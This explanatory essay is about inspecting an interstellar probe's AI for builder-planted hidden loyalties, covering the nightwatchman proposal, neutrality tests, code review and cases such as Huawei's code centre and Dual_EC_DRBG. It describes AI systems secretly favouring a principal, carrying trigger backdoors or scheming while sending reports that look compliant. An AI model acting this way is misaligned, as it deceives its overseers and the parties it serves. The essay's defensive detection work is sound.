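# Checking the AI of Interstellar Probes for Hidden Loyalties Before Launch

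## Why a probe's AI must be checked before launch

An interstellar probe is an uncrewed spacecraft that travels to another star. A radio signal takes more than four years to reach even the nearest one, so the probe needs an AI that can run the mission alone. Some writers on the long-run settlement of space would also have the AI hold or police the star system on arrival, on behalf of everyone with a claim, until people decide who owns what.

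The *probe AI* is the system that steers the probe and acts for it at the destination without supervision. It works under a *mandate*, the agreed written rules on what it may and must do, and for whom. The *parties* are the states, companies and groups with a stake in the mission. Some are also *builders*, meaning they write, train or manufacture part of the probe AI.

Suppose ten parties send a probe to a star ten light-years away, and one of them trained its AI. After arrival, the AI turns away ships that have no right to be there, keeps the peace and sends home reports that match the mandate line by line. But when two claims conflict and the mandate's wording is unclear, the AI tends to favor the party that trained it. When it has spare factory capacity, it builds where that party will later want to settle. The other nine parties never agreed to this. They may not notice for decades or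 even thousands of years, if they notice at all, and by then nothing else in the star system will be strong enough to resist the AI.

No one has inspected an interstellar probe's AI before launch, because no such probe exists. Evidence about what the nine could have inspected, and how much they could have learned, has to come from software security, arms control, electronic voting and audits of current AI models.

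### The nightwatchman proposal

The fullest description of an AI with this kind of power is *A nightwatchman on every probe*, published on 26 August 2026 by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle the arrival of very advanced AI. It proposes putting an artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system far more capable than any human, on every probe that leaves the solar system. The ASI would be an AI version of the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman" state, which enforces contracts, protects property, defends its people and does nothing else.

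The argument for putting it on board starts with the distances involved. On Earth a government can punish a crime, but if an aggressor conquers an occupied galaxy, the neighbouring galaxies may need millions of years to learn of it and prepare a response, and each would rather leave the fighting to someone else. Even a single star system without a government could do a lot of damage. Its inhabitants could join a race for unclaimed resources and use up much of what they take just to go faster. They could create suffering on a scale that Earth has never seen, behind defences that no neighbour can break. They might even be able to trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that anyone could ever trigger it deliberately.

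The nightwatchman would enforce a short universal code at every star: respect property rights, do not destroy the universe, and do not create astronomical suffering. It would keep a "decisive strategic advantage" over the colony, so nobody there could overpower it. It would watch the growth of industry and the creation of any new ASI, and it or a trusted delegate would audit the colony's computing. It would let a probe leave only if the probe carried a copy of the nightwatchman and followed the rules against wasteful racing. People in different star systems could ask it to monitor and enforce their contracts, and it might collect taxes. It would leave everything else to the inhabitants.

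The idea predates this proposal. Forethought points to a comment by Avi Parrack on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, and to others who have been thinking along these lines for a while. It also quotes a passing remark that a nightwatchman on each colonising probe might stop the colony from seizing resources that belong to others. The remark comes from the space governance supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that a team of AI forecasters released in July 2026 and describe as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China hold back superintelligence until 2040, and the superintelligences then help governments plan the settlement of space, including the type of auction used to allocate galaxies. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the team kept the material on space out of the main text because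 it might put off policymakers in Washington. The same post stresses that the two governments do not trust each other, so any deal must hold up even if each side expects the other to cheat as hard as it can. An agreement to share probes would presumably have to meet the same standard.

Neither text is close to an engineering design, but both show how much authority the parties would hand over. The AI's remit is narrower than a government's, yet almost every item in it leaves room for favouritism. The AI has to judge whether a new shipyard is a threat, whether a disputed asteroid already belongs to someone, and whose computers to audit first. Better drafting would remove some of this room, but probably not all of it. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040*, a reader quotes the supplement as saying that an advanced ASI might need to reflect at length to find the precise bounds of its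 rules on torture and slavery. When a clause leaves that much to interpretation, the parties depend on the AI to interpret it in good faith.

Forethought wants a nightwatchman in place by the time the first probe leaves that could win a race for space or that carries technology advanced enough to cause a galaxy-wide disaster, because a rogue colony may be able to outrun or overpower a nightwatchman that arrives later. Probes that are very slow or cannot replicate themselves are exempt. Nobody knows how capable a probe must be to meet either condition. The first one that does will have the greatest need for a trustworthy AI, but inspectors will have had the least practice when they check it.

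The people who proposed the nightwatchmen support the scheme only conditionally. They think that people will eventually be able to build provably secure AI systems with precisely specified remits. If that turns out to be wrong, and nobody can get strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code, they write that "we would probably oppose it". They also accept that the scheme locks in whatever code the nightwatchmen start with, requires extensive surveillance, and creates a single point of vulnerability if all the nightwatchmen are identical, though varied designs bring their own risks.

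The text describes the required guarantee as 100% reliability, though a footnote relaxes this to an expected number of failures far below one across all civilisations and the whole future. Forethought's round numbers, billions of galaxies with millions of star systems in each, give at least 10^15 systems to guard. If they failed independently, each would need a failure probability far below one in 10^15. The text suggests that this could be achieved with backups, error correction and formally verified software, which comes with a machine-checked proof that it meets a written specification.

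This calculation doesn't hold if someone installs a loyalty on purpose. Backups and error correction protect software against random change, but they would preserve a planted preference along with everything else. The failures also wouldn't be independent. Every probe that leaves a colony has to carry a copy of the nightwatchman, so a preference in the first copy would spread to every star that people settle from there.

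### How late a correction arrives

Probe builders would have to give their probes a good deal of autonomy even without the policing. Centauri Dreams' *Future AI* (2019) points out that today's spacecraft can enter a safe mode or steer around a hazard, but many problems still require time-consuming contact with Earth. A probe that reaches Alpha Centauri would have to brake into orbit in a double-star system, release smaller probes and coordinate communication with them before a reply from Earth could arrive.

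Let a probe leave in year 0 and travel at a fraction *b* of the speed of light. In year *t*, by clocks on Earth, it is *bt* light-years away. A message that leaves Earth in year *T* has covered *t* − *T* light-years by then. The message catches the probe when the two distances are equal:

*t* − *T* = *bt*, and therefore *t* = *T* / (1 − *b*).

If a probe travels at 90% of the speed of light, a warning sent from Earth 10 years after launch reaches it in year 100, when it is 90 light-years away. At 99% of the speed of light, the same warning arrives in year 1,000. At 10%, it arrives in year 11, and the delay hardly matters.

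The formula assumes that the probe is still under way. If the target star is closer than 90 light-years, the fast probe in the first example arrives before the warning. For a star at distance *D*, the probe arrives in year *D*/*b* and the message in year *T* + *D*, so the message arrives first only if it leaves before year *D*(1 − *b*)/*b*. The table gives this deadline for a probe at nine-tenths of light speed, ignoring the time it needs to accelerate and brake.

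| Distance to the star | Probe arrives | Last chance to send a correction that gets there first | Shortest time from misconduct to the arrival of a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 light-years (Alpha Centauri) | year 5 | 6 months after launch | 9 years |
| 10 light-years | year 11 | 13 months after launch | 20 years |
| 100 light-years | year 111 | 11 years after launch | 200 years |
| 1,000 light-years | year 1,111 | 111 years after launch | 2,000 years |

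At 99% of light speed, the deadline for the star ten light-years away shrinks from thirteen months to about five weeks. We should expect such speeds if the race for resources that Forethought fears begins, because a party that wants to be first will keep pushing its probes closer to the speed of light.

The last column adds the time a signal takes to reach Earth to the time a reply takes to return. If a probe's AI misbehaves at a star ten light-years away, Earth can't find out for ten years, and a reply takes ten more. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that historical empires held together with delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. A one-way message to Alpha Centauri takes about seventeen times as long.

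Even these figures assume that someone on Earth can see the misconduct. Forethought gives the example of two people, one on Earth and one in the Andromeda galaxy, who each agree to run certain kinds of minds on their computers for the other's sake. From space, computers running different kinds of minds probably look about the same. The person on Earth could keep up his side for two million years before hearing that the other never did. The nightwatchman is supposed to solve this by checking on the spot, but the person on Earth must then trust its reports instead of his trading partner. If the nightwatchman favors one side, its reports are unlikely to reveal it.

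### Whether the parties could repair a mistake later

One objection is that the parties could still deal with a problem in the AI after launch by sending updates, sending a faster probe with a better AI, or relying on the probes at neighbouring stars.

Forethought's proposal already has nightwatchmen accept policy changes from legitimate authorities, for instance after a vote to add a new prohibition or after someone discovers a new way to destroy the universe. This could work well for honest mistakes, because an AI that means to follow its mandate but has a wrong number in a table will accept the correction whenever it arrives. But if the AI has a concealed preference, an update helps only if the AI obeys it, and the parties have no one at the star who can force it to, because they deliberately made the nightwatchman too strong for that. Whatever the design, sufficiently distant settlements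 will also stop receiving messages from the centre as the universe expands.

Requiring the AI to obey every update would create another risk, because a channel that can override anything is a target for anyone who wants to control the probe. Forethought notes that if the code is too easy to update, rogue actors may simply alter it. The parties would also still need to know before launch that the channel really binds the AI and that each party has the say over it that the mandate promises.

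A follow-up probe is unlikely to catch the first one unless the first is slow. Suppose the first travels at 0.9 of light speed and the second leaves ten years later at 0.99. The second catches up in year 110, 99 light-years out. If the target is only ten light-years away, the first probe arrives in year 11 and the second in year 20. If the parties wait for evidence of misconduct before launching the second probe, they see it in year 21 at the earliest, and the second probe arrives in year 31, twenty years after the first.

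How much the first probe can build in the twenty years depends on how fast its industry grows. If its industry doubled every year, a rate chosen only for illustration, it would grow about 500-fold in nine years and about a million-fold in twenty. The pursuer arrives with only what it could carry. It might still win if attack is much easier than defence at that level of technology, but then the colonies would also be vulnerable to attack from one another. If defence is easier, the pursuer loses. By contrast, if the first probe travels at a tenth of light speed, a pursuer that leaves ten years later at 0.9 of light speed overtakes it little more than a year after setting out. The case for checking everything before launch therefore applies to fast probes that can replicate, which are the ones the nightwatchman proposal covers.

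Neighbouring probes could respond sooner than Earth, which might help some missions. A probe five light-years from the offender would see the misconduct after five years, and help travelling at near light speed would arrive about five years later. This does not help if the neighbour carries a copy of the same AI with the same preference. Even a sound neighbour would have to be willing to intervene and able to overcome an offender that has had ten years to prepare.

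The threat of punishment might keep the builder honest even if nobody can undo the damage at the star, because the builder lives in the solar system, at least at first, and has property and a reputation to lose. But the threat works only if the other parties eventually find out and can prove that the builder planted the loyalty on purpose. It is also unclear how well it would deter a builder if punishment could be decades or centuries away, since states fall and companies dissolve in that time. The delay makes the crime less attractive too, because a loyalty to someone who no longer exists is worth little, although a claim to a star system can pass to heirs. Astral Codex Ten expects that people will probably have conquered ageing by the time the scenario gets to superintelligence, in which case the builder could still be alive to benefit.

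### What counts as a hidden loyalty

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026), a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, gives the definition that most of the recent work uses. An AI is secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor and nobody has disclosed this to its operators, auditors or users. That actor, called the *principal*, may be a state, an executive at an AI company or anyone else with power. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarises the paper, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally, a condition that matters a great deal for inspection. "Hidden loyalty" is another name for this deliberately installed, undisclosed disposition.

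Hidden loyalties differ along two dimensions. *Activation breadth* describes when the loyalty affects behaviour. At the narrow end, it does so only under one specific condition, such as a dispute over a particular moon. At the broad end, the AI checks every situation for a chance to help its principal. *Action space breadth* describes what the AI then does. It may take one action that its maker fixed in advance, such as ruling for the builder in that dispute, or it may use its own judgement to choose whatever serves the principal best.

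A probe AI whose loyalty is narrow on both dimensions could behave perfectly for a thousand years and then make a single biased ruling. Testing would reveal the loyalty only if one of the tests happened to meet its condition. A loyalty that is broad on both dimensions would affect the AI's behavior all the time, but nothing would stand out. The AI might survey the builder's preferred planets first, search a rival's ships slightly more strictly, or interpret an unclear clause in the builder's favor, and each choice would have a respectable reason. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* identifies loyalties that are broad on at least one dimension as the most concerning, but experiments so far have covered only part of the range. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, for example, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave test models a narrow loyalty and measured how often auditors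 caught it.

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) order possible hidden loyalties by sophistication. The first is systematic political bias, which they consider the least worrying because ordinary evaluations catch it fairly easily. Next are basic backdoors, which are already feasible and use a trigger phrase to switch on a harmful behaviour. The most sophisticated is a model that schemes for its principal in all kinds of situations without a trigger. They think present models lack the awareness, intelligence and agency for this, but may acquire them in the near future. Those limits are somewhat reassuring about today's chatbots, but they don't apply to a nightwatchman, which is specified to be a superintelligence.

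*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that the benefit of controlling AI systems rises as they become more capable and autonomous, so the motive to plant a hidden loyalty grows too. Few systems would have more autonomy than a probe AI at another star. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* raises the concern that a single country or company could turn a temporary technological lead into lasting superiority by grabbing unowned resources, and it considers only resources within the solar system.

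A hidden loyalty is easy to confuse with accidental misalignment, in which training leaves an AI with goals that nobody wanted. In one form, called "emergent misalignment", a model trained on a narrow task behaves badly far outside it. An accidentally misaligned AI might be just as dangerous at another star, but it favours nobody in particular. A hidden loyalty is planted deliberately, by someone who may know which inspections are coming and prepare for them. Kwon and colleagues think inspectors can take advantage of the fact that the loyalty has a specific beneficiary. Instead of searching for every imaginable bad goal, they can test whether the AI treats particular parties differently. On a shared probe, they can start with the parties named in the mandate, but the beneficiary could also be one engineer, or a government that never joined the mission.

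It can be hard to tell whether an AI's apparent loyalty is accidental or designed. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed model that regularly consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The model was Grok 4 and the person was Elon Musk, whose company xAI built the model and described the behaviour as unintended. If it was unintended, it was not strictly a hidden loyalty, though it looked a lot like one from the outside. Parties that found the same pattern in a probe's AI would want it removed whatever the explanation, and would then have to argue about whether to accuse the builder.

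When a preference is stated openly, the other parties can respond to it. Suppose the mandate gives the party that paid for the engines first choice of a landing site. The others may find this unfair, but they can read it, bargain over it, or refuse to sign. Astral Codex Ten imagines a stage of *AI 2040* at which countries build their own values into their AIs, which then bargain with one another, and everyone knows that each AI is partial. Kwon and colleagues think that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties. They call for technical methods to detect secret loyalties, which are designed to escape all three.

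### Why inspectors cannot simply read the AI

If the probe's AI were an ordinary program, inspectors could at least read it. Programmers write explicit instructions, so a rule that favours the builder would have to appear somewhere in the code. Finding it among millions of lines may be very hard, but an inspector who found it could show the line to the other parties, and they could see what it does.

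Most of today's advanced AI instead consists of *neural networks*, which turn an input into an output through a very long series of additions, multiplications and other simple operations. The numbers that the network multiplies by are its *weights*, and a large model has billions or more. The weights start out random, so the output is nonsense at first. The training software runs an example through the network, compares the output with the desired one, and calculates for every weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error. It then shifts all the weights a tiny step in the better direction and moves on to the next examples. A language model is usually trained first to predict the next word of a text. Later rounds of training adjust the weights so that the model follows instructions and behaves in ways that its developers, or their automated graders, score highly.

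People choose the training examples, the scoring and the design of the network, but they don't write rules for the AI's behaviour. Training produces a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the AI behaves. No single weight means "favour the builder", because each behaviour depends on many weights and each weight affects many behaviours. An inspector could have the whole file, know it is genuine, and still not know what the AI would do in a dispute over a moon.

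Banerjee and Aarne note that tools can flag an unauthorised change to a program's code, but a change that enters through the training data becomes part of what the model has learned and leaves no obvious trace in the finished system. Researchers can still question the model, put it in staged situations, measure its internal activity, and examine the data and records from its training. The evidence from these methods varies in strength, and none of them directly shows an inspector what the AI will do.

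A probe's AI might not be a neural network like today's. Astral Codex Ten describes a best case in which researchers replace current systems with something more mathematical that they can prove things about. Until someone builds that, it is realistic to assume a mixture of a trained model and conventionally written software. The model would make the difficult judgements, while the software would load the model, check the signatures on incoming orders, control who may change the mandate, and operate the engines and factories. A builder could give itself an advantage in either part.

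## Defining builder privileges and reviewing the code for them

Before inspectors examine the probe's software or question its model, they need a written statement of what they are looking for. "Bias towards the builder" is too vague, because almost every decision the AI makes will help someone. If it awards an asteroid to the builder, the builder may have had the best claim. The inspectors want to know whether any other party in the builder's position would also have received it.

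### The neutrality condition

*Neutrality* means that exchanging the parties' identities in a situation exchanges their treatment and changes nothing else. Treat the AI as a function *f* that turns a situation *s* into an action, and let *p* be any exchange of the parties' identities. The AI is neutral if, for every *s* and every *p*,

*f*(*p*(*s*)) = *p*(*f*(*s*)).

The left and right sides must give the same result. On the left, someone swaps the names before the AI decides. On the right, the AI decides first, and then someone swaps the names in its decision.

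Suppose parties A, B and C all claim the same asteroid belt. The mandate gives two-thirds of it to whoever files first, one-third to whoever files second, and nothing to anyone later. In situation *s*, A files in March, B in May and C in August. Let *p* swap A and B, so that in *p*(*s*) B files in March and A in May. The table compares a neutral AI with one secretly loyal to A.

| | A receives | B receives | C receives |
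|---|---|---|---|
| Situation *s*, either AI | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Situation *p*(*s*), neutral AI | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Situation *p*(*s*), AI loyal to A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

When B files first, the loyal AI finds some fault in B's paperwork and splits the belt evenly, which looks like a sensible compromise. When A files first, it follows the mandate exactly. The favour, worth a sixth of the belt, is visible only when the two rulings are compared.

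Ties are especially useful to inspectors because a single ruling can reveal a violation. If all three parties file on the same day with equally good claims, exchanging their names doesn't change the situation, so *p*(*s*) = *s* and the condition becomes *f*(*s*) = *p*(*f*(*s*)). The AI can give each party a third, give nobody anything, or hold a fair lottery, in which case *f*(*s*) represents the odds rather than the result of the draw. If it awards the whole belt to A without a lottery, it violates the condition.

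Ten parties can exchange identities in more than 3.6 million ways, but inspectors need to consider only the nine swaps between the builder and one other party. Any reordering of ten names is a chain of such swaps, so if the condition holds for all nine in every situation, it holds for every exchange. Covering every situation is the hard part because nobody can list them all. Tests can only sample them, and a proof would have to cover them all without listing them.

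The action also has to include more than rulings, because inspectors who compare only rulings would miss an AI that answers the builder's messages sooner or leaves a fact out of a report.

### Where the condition falls short

A mandate can openly assign unequal shares. Suppose A paid for half the mission and the mandate gives it half of every asteroid belt. An obedient AI will then fail the test that swaps the names in a dispute, because A still gets half after the swap. Inspectors can fix this by also swapping the names in the mandate, so that B is entitled to half, and checking that the AI serves B as faithfully as it served A. If it does, the inequality comes entirely from the mandate, which everyone signed.

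The rule "first to arrive keeps" passes without repair. If A and B are swapped, the belt goes to B whenever B arrived first. But if A's probes left twenty years before anyone else's, B never arrives first and A gets everything. The condition misses this because it compares rulings in imagined situations and takes no account of how often each occurs. The rule also rewards the race for resources that worries Forethought. But the parties can at least see the rule, so they can estimate who would win under it and bargain accordingly.

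The same rule is harder to deal with when it is vague. Suppose the mandate does not define "arriving", which could mean entering the star system, landing, or sending proof home. None of these readings favors a builder by name, but the first benefits a builder whose probes travel fast and land slowly. An AI that always adopts that reading would pass every test that swaps the builders' names. The parties should therefore settle such definitions early, preferably before anyone knows whose probes will be fastest.

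An AI can also be loyal to a doctrine, for example by favouring settlements run according to a particular religion or economic theory. It will still favour whichever settlement holds the doctrine after inspectors exchange the names, and if only A's people hold it, A gains almost as much as from an AI loyal to A. Kwon and colleagues define a secret loyalty by the specific actor it serves, so loyalty to a doctrine alone might not count as one. Inspectors can exchange the doctrines along with the names, but then they have to decide which differences between parties the AI may take into account. A settlement's safety record probably should affect how often the AI inspects it, but its religion probably shouldn't. Inspectors have to make the same decision about ship designs, languages and home ports, since any of these could identify a party whose name they have removed.

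So the formula is usable only with a list of the differences that are allowed to affect the AI's decisions and a list of those that are not. An exchange has to swap everything on the second list. The parties will argue about what goes on that list, and they should do so before the inspection begins.

They also need a list of possible principals, including outsiders. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that this list is large but finite, because only so many states, companies, AI laboratories and powerful individuals are plausible beneficiaries. But checking each of them takes a lot of work, because distinguishing systematic favouritism from noise requires testing the AI in many varied situations.

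Even with a complete set of lists, inspectors have to check both that the AI is neutral and that it follows the mandate. An AI that seizes the belt for itself and expels A, B and C is neutral between them but violates the mandate.

### Where a privilege could sit

An advantage for the builder could sit in any of five places, and reading helps less in some of them than in others.

| Place | What the advantage would be | What a reader can establish |
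|---|---|---|
| The mandate | A clause or definition that suits one party | Its full wording, before anyone signs |
| The list of recognised authorities | More say over the probe than the mandate grants | Who appears on the list and what each may order |
| Ordinary code | A rule that treats one party's requests differently | What each line does, given enough time |
| Numerical constants | A threshold or setting that suits one party | The number, though often not the reason for it |
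| The weights | A learned preference | Almost nothing about behaviour |

If the AI accepts policy updates from legitimate authorities, as the nightwatchmen would, the probe has to carry a definition of who they are. Today's engineers would probably use a list of cryptographic keys. An authority signs an order with a private key that only it holds, and the probe checks the signature with a matching public key. Reviewers would trace every key on the list to its holder, confirm how many signatures each kind of order requires, and find out who can add or retire a key. A party that can meet the signature requirement alone needs no other privilege, because it could order the probe to change its mandate or replace its weights.

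### How rival parties can review the same code

The parties can check the human-written parts by adapting the code review that software companies already use, but these reviewers trust neither the author nor one another.

The builders first hand over the source code, any third-party components, the constants, the list of authorities, and the tools that turn the code into runnable software. Each party keeps the files on its own machines and calculates their *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of a file changes. If the ten hashes match, every party received the same version.

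Each party then appoints its own team, and the teams write up their findings before comparing notes. This stops one confident reviewer from setting everybody's opinion. It also lets the parties estimate roughly how many defects both teams missed. Suppose one team reports 40 defects and another reports 30, with 12 on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. It therefore probably found about 30% of all the defects, which suggests a total of 100. Together the teams have found 58, so about 42 remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The calculation assumes that all defects are equally easy to find and that the teams don't share blind spots. Neither assumption is likely to hold for a privilege that someone deliberately hid, so the parties should treat the estimate as a minimum.

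Next, a named reviewer from each party signs off on every line or small block, recording what it does and which clause of the mandate or engineering need it serves. The builders remove any block that nobody can justify. If a reviewer covers 150 lines an hour, a million lines take about 6,700 hours, or four working years. Ten parties would need forty person-years, which is surely manageable for an interstellar mission. For a hundred million lines they would need 4,000 person-years, which is a good reason to keep the software small.

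The parties then publish the code and give outsiders several months to challenge it, with rewards for anyone who finds a fault. Each fix restarts the challenge period for the part of the code it changes. Some parties will object to publishing software that steers a probe or arms a nightwatchman, because it could have military uses. They could publish the parts that make rulings and check signatures and keep the engine controls for closed review, but fewer people would then examine those controls.

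A shared log records who made each change, who approved it and why. Each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so rewriting an old entry changes every hash after it. When reviewers find a suspicious line of code, they can use the log to see who wrote it and what else that person changed. The log could also give the other parties the evidence they need to hold a builder responsible.

### The centre that inspected Huawei's code

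British officials spent at least ten years on an inspection of this sort. In November 2010 the Chinese telecoms company Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. Its security-cleared staff examine the source code of equipment that British networks use. A board oversaw the work and reported on it each year. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy.

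The inspectors had trouble getting the right code. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2018 that Huawei's headquarters had sent only a subset of the source code to Banbury. Huawei sent all of it again in 2017, and every new package contained more code than the inspectors had seen before.

The inspectors also had trouble showing that the code they read was the code in the networks. They and Huawei picked four products and tried to rebuild each from source code to match the version on sale. They succeeded with one, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software versions that the networks didn't have, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). The inspectors had not finished validating the other three. Eight years after the centre opened, the board still could not be confident that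 the centre's inspectors were reading the source code of the software that British networks ran. A probe's inspectors would need a separate set of methods to show that the code they read is the code on the probe.

The inspectors were good at finding faults. In 2018 a staff of 38 completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. One version of the software for a mobile base station contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, and 304 partial copies. A later version had only six full copies, but it still appeared to contain ten publicly known vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006. In some places the code redefined a "safe" function so that it ran the unsafe one, which the board said made an auditor's job exceptionally hard. According to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance',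 NCSC reports*, the centre found a nationally significant vulnerability in 2019, which Huawei fixed before anyone exploited it.

The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not think Chinese state interference had caused them. That is somewhat reassuring about Huawei's intentions, but it would do little to reassure the parties to a probe. In code this untidy, a reviewer who finds one more unsafe function has no particular reason to think it was deliberate, and a builder who did plant one could plausibly call it a mistake. I expect careful parties would reject such code before the review starts.

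The centre had described many of these problems in a 2016 report. Huawei rejected the findings at the time, but the board later concluded that the centre had been right. Engineers can patch the equipment in a phone network while such a dispute continues, but an unresolved finding on a probe has to block the launch, because otherwise the builder can prolong the dispute until the probe has left.

Huawei eventually made some progress. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* counted eight product builds in 2020 that inspectors could easily link to their source code, but found no overall improvement in software quality that year. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reported that the government had not published a later report, and TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite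 continued presence* reported that it has since ended the board's work.

### The public review of Swiss Post's voting system

Swiss federal rules require a public review of any electronic voting system above a certain scale and entitle anyone to examine, compile and run the code and publish what they find. Swiss Post wanted approval to offer a new system to the whole electorate. It published the certified source code on 7 February 2019, and more than 3,000 people joined an official test of the system's defences, according to the International Post Corporation's *Error in the source code discovered and rectified* (2019).

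On 12 March, *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 2019) reported a flaw in the part of the system meant to prove that nobody had altered the votes.

Electronic ballots arrive encrypted, and servers shuffle them before decryption so that nobody can tell who cast which. Haines, Goré and Tiwari (2023) compare the shuffle to a physical ballot box. A dishonest server could replace some ballots during the shuffle, so each server has to publish a mathematical proof that the same ballots came out in a new order, without revealing the order. In the Swiss system, this proof relied on public numbers and was only sound if nobody knew a secret relationship between them. The system provided no evidence of how the numbers had been generated. A server that knew the relationship could have changed votes and still produced a proof that passed.

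Haines, Lewis and colleagues, in *How not to prove your election outcome*, constructed false proofs that the system's own checks accepted, and published them so that others could confirm this. They also found a flaw in the software's proof of correct decryption. The system's security report described a different version of that proof, which appeared to be correct, so a reviewer who read only the report could have missed the flaw.

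One of the weaknesses also affected an older version of the system, which four cantons had used since 2016. Swiss Post withheld that version from the vote of 19 May 2019. The Swiss Federal Chancellery said in *Federal Chancellery to review e-voting* that it had no indication that anyone had manipulated earlier votes.

Outsiders reported a serious flaw in already certified code 33 days after it was published, which is strong evidence for a public challenge period. Swiss Post's official access terms would have required the researchers to keep quiet about a vulnerability for 45 days after their last exchange with the owners, so they worked from copies circulating online and agreed a timetable with the authorities afterwards. The number of participants probably mattered less than whether a few of them understood the mathematics. The parties to a probe should therefore avoid access terms that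 deter such people.

Haines and colleagues went on to examine other vote-shuffling software and found that unexplained numbers of this kind were fairly widespread.

### Dual_EC_DRBG and constants that nobody can explain

The best-known case of suspicious constants comes from encryption. Encryption requires random numbers that outsiders can't guess, and computers usually produce them by stretching a short random seed into a long stream. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard with four ways to do this. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. It used two fixed constants, and the standard did not explain where they came from.

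In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, pointed out in a short conference talk that a secret number might connect the two constants. Whoever chose the constants could know that number and use it to predict all later output from a small sample. Nobody else could feasibly work out the number from the constants alone. Shumow and Ferguson did not accuse anyone of choosing the constants this way. In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST advised against using the generator that month and removed it from the standard in 2015.

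A team could have approved every line of a program that implemented Dual_EC_DRBG, because each step followed the standard. The advantage lay in what one party might know about how two of the standard's constants were chosen. A later incident at Juniper Networks, which makes firewalls, showed that replacing one constant can be enough to give someone that advantage. In 2015 the company disclosed unauthorised code in its products, and researchers found that someone had replaced a Dual_EC constant several years earlier. Whoever held the secret behind the new constant could decrypt customers' traffic.

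The remedy is to generate constants by a public procedure that anyone can repeat. SHA-256, a widely used hashing method, takes most of its constants from the cube roots of the first 64 prime numbers, which its designers could not influence.

But they did choose the procedure, and square roots or the digits of pi would have looked just as innocent. If a procedure involves ten decisions with four reasonable options each, its author can choose from about a million versions. Even if only one constant in a million has the property the author wants, searching through those versions gives a fair chance of finding it. Daniel Bernstein, Tanja Lange and colleagues demonstrated this problem in 2014 for the mathematical curves used in encryption.

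The parties can avoid it by agreeing on the whole procedure first and drawing its starting value afterwards. Each party picks a random number and publishes the number's hash, which commits the party to the number without revealing it. Once all the hashes are public, the parties reveal their numbers, check them against the hashes, and combine them into the starting value. If even one party picked its number at random and kept it secret, the others could not have chosen the outcome. The last party to reveal its number could still refuse if it dislikes the result, so the rules need to penalise refusal.

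Drawing lots only works for constants that could have been almost any number. The parties can't draw lots for the size at which the AI treats a shipyard as a threat, so reviewers need a written derivation of that number. They can also move it up or down by 10% and see who gains. If the limit is 10,000 tonnes, and the builder's standard shipyard comes to 9,900 while everyone else's comes to 10,500, the builder needs to explain why the limit falls between them.

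### What reviewers miss, and why they can't read weights

Reviewers can read a line carefully and still misjudge it. In 2015 the Underhanded C Contest worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative on a task about nuclear inspections. Entrants wrote short programs to compare warhead measurements. The programs had to look sound to a reviewer but give a false result when it mattered. The probe's reviewers would face a much longer program, and any privilege in it might depend on how several parts interact. Teams that divide the code among themselves are particularly likely to miss such a privilege, so at least one team should follow a dispute through the software from the first claim to the final ruling.

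None of this works for the weights. No single weight corresponds to a particular clause, so reviewers have nothing to sign off. The change log doesn't help much either, because one training step can alter every weight. If the builder planted only a general goal and left the AI to judge what serves it, the weights wouldn't contain a list of favours, even if a reader could understand them.

Reviewers can, however, check the ordinary code that controls the model's input. Suppose this code replaces the parties' names with randomly assigned labels before each dispute reaches the model, and restores them in the ruling. The model might always favour the party labelled "A", but each party is equally likely to get that label. If only the names identify the parties, every party's odds satisfy the neutrality condition, whatever the weights contain. At a real star, the AI would also observe where ships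 come from, how their engines burn and what language their crews speak, which could reveal who the parties are. It would need to recognise them anyway to enforce their contracts with one another, so the software could hide their identities for some decisions but not all.

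## Matching the launched system to the inspected code

Reviewers approve source code, which a probe's computers can't run directly. A program called a *compiler* first translates it into an *executable*, a file of machine instructions for a particular kind of processor. Somebody then copies the executable into the probe's memory, where the processor runs it. A builder could leave the reviewed source unchanged and alter something at a later step.

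| Step | What could differ from what the reviewers approved | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Public source to release package | The package contains a file that the public source lacks | Compare the two file by file |
| Release package to executable | The compiler adds or changes instructions | Rebuild independently, using different compilers |
| Executable to memory | Somebody loads another file, or replaces the right one later | Read the memory back and compare hashes |
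| Memory to processor | The processor departs from its published design | Destroy and examine sample chips, and run chips from rival makers side by side |
| Test hall to launch | Somebody swaps a circuit board or a whole computer | Seals, cameras and joint custody |

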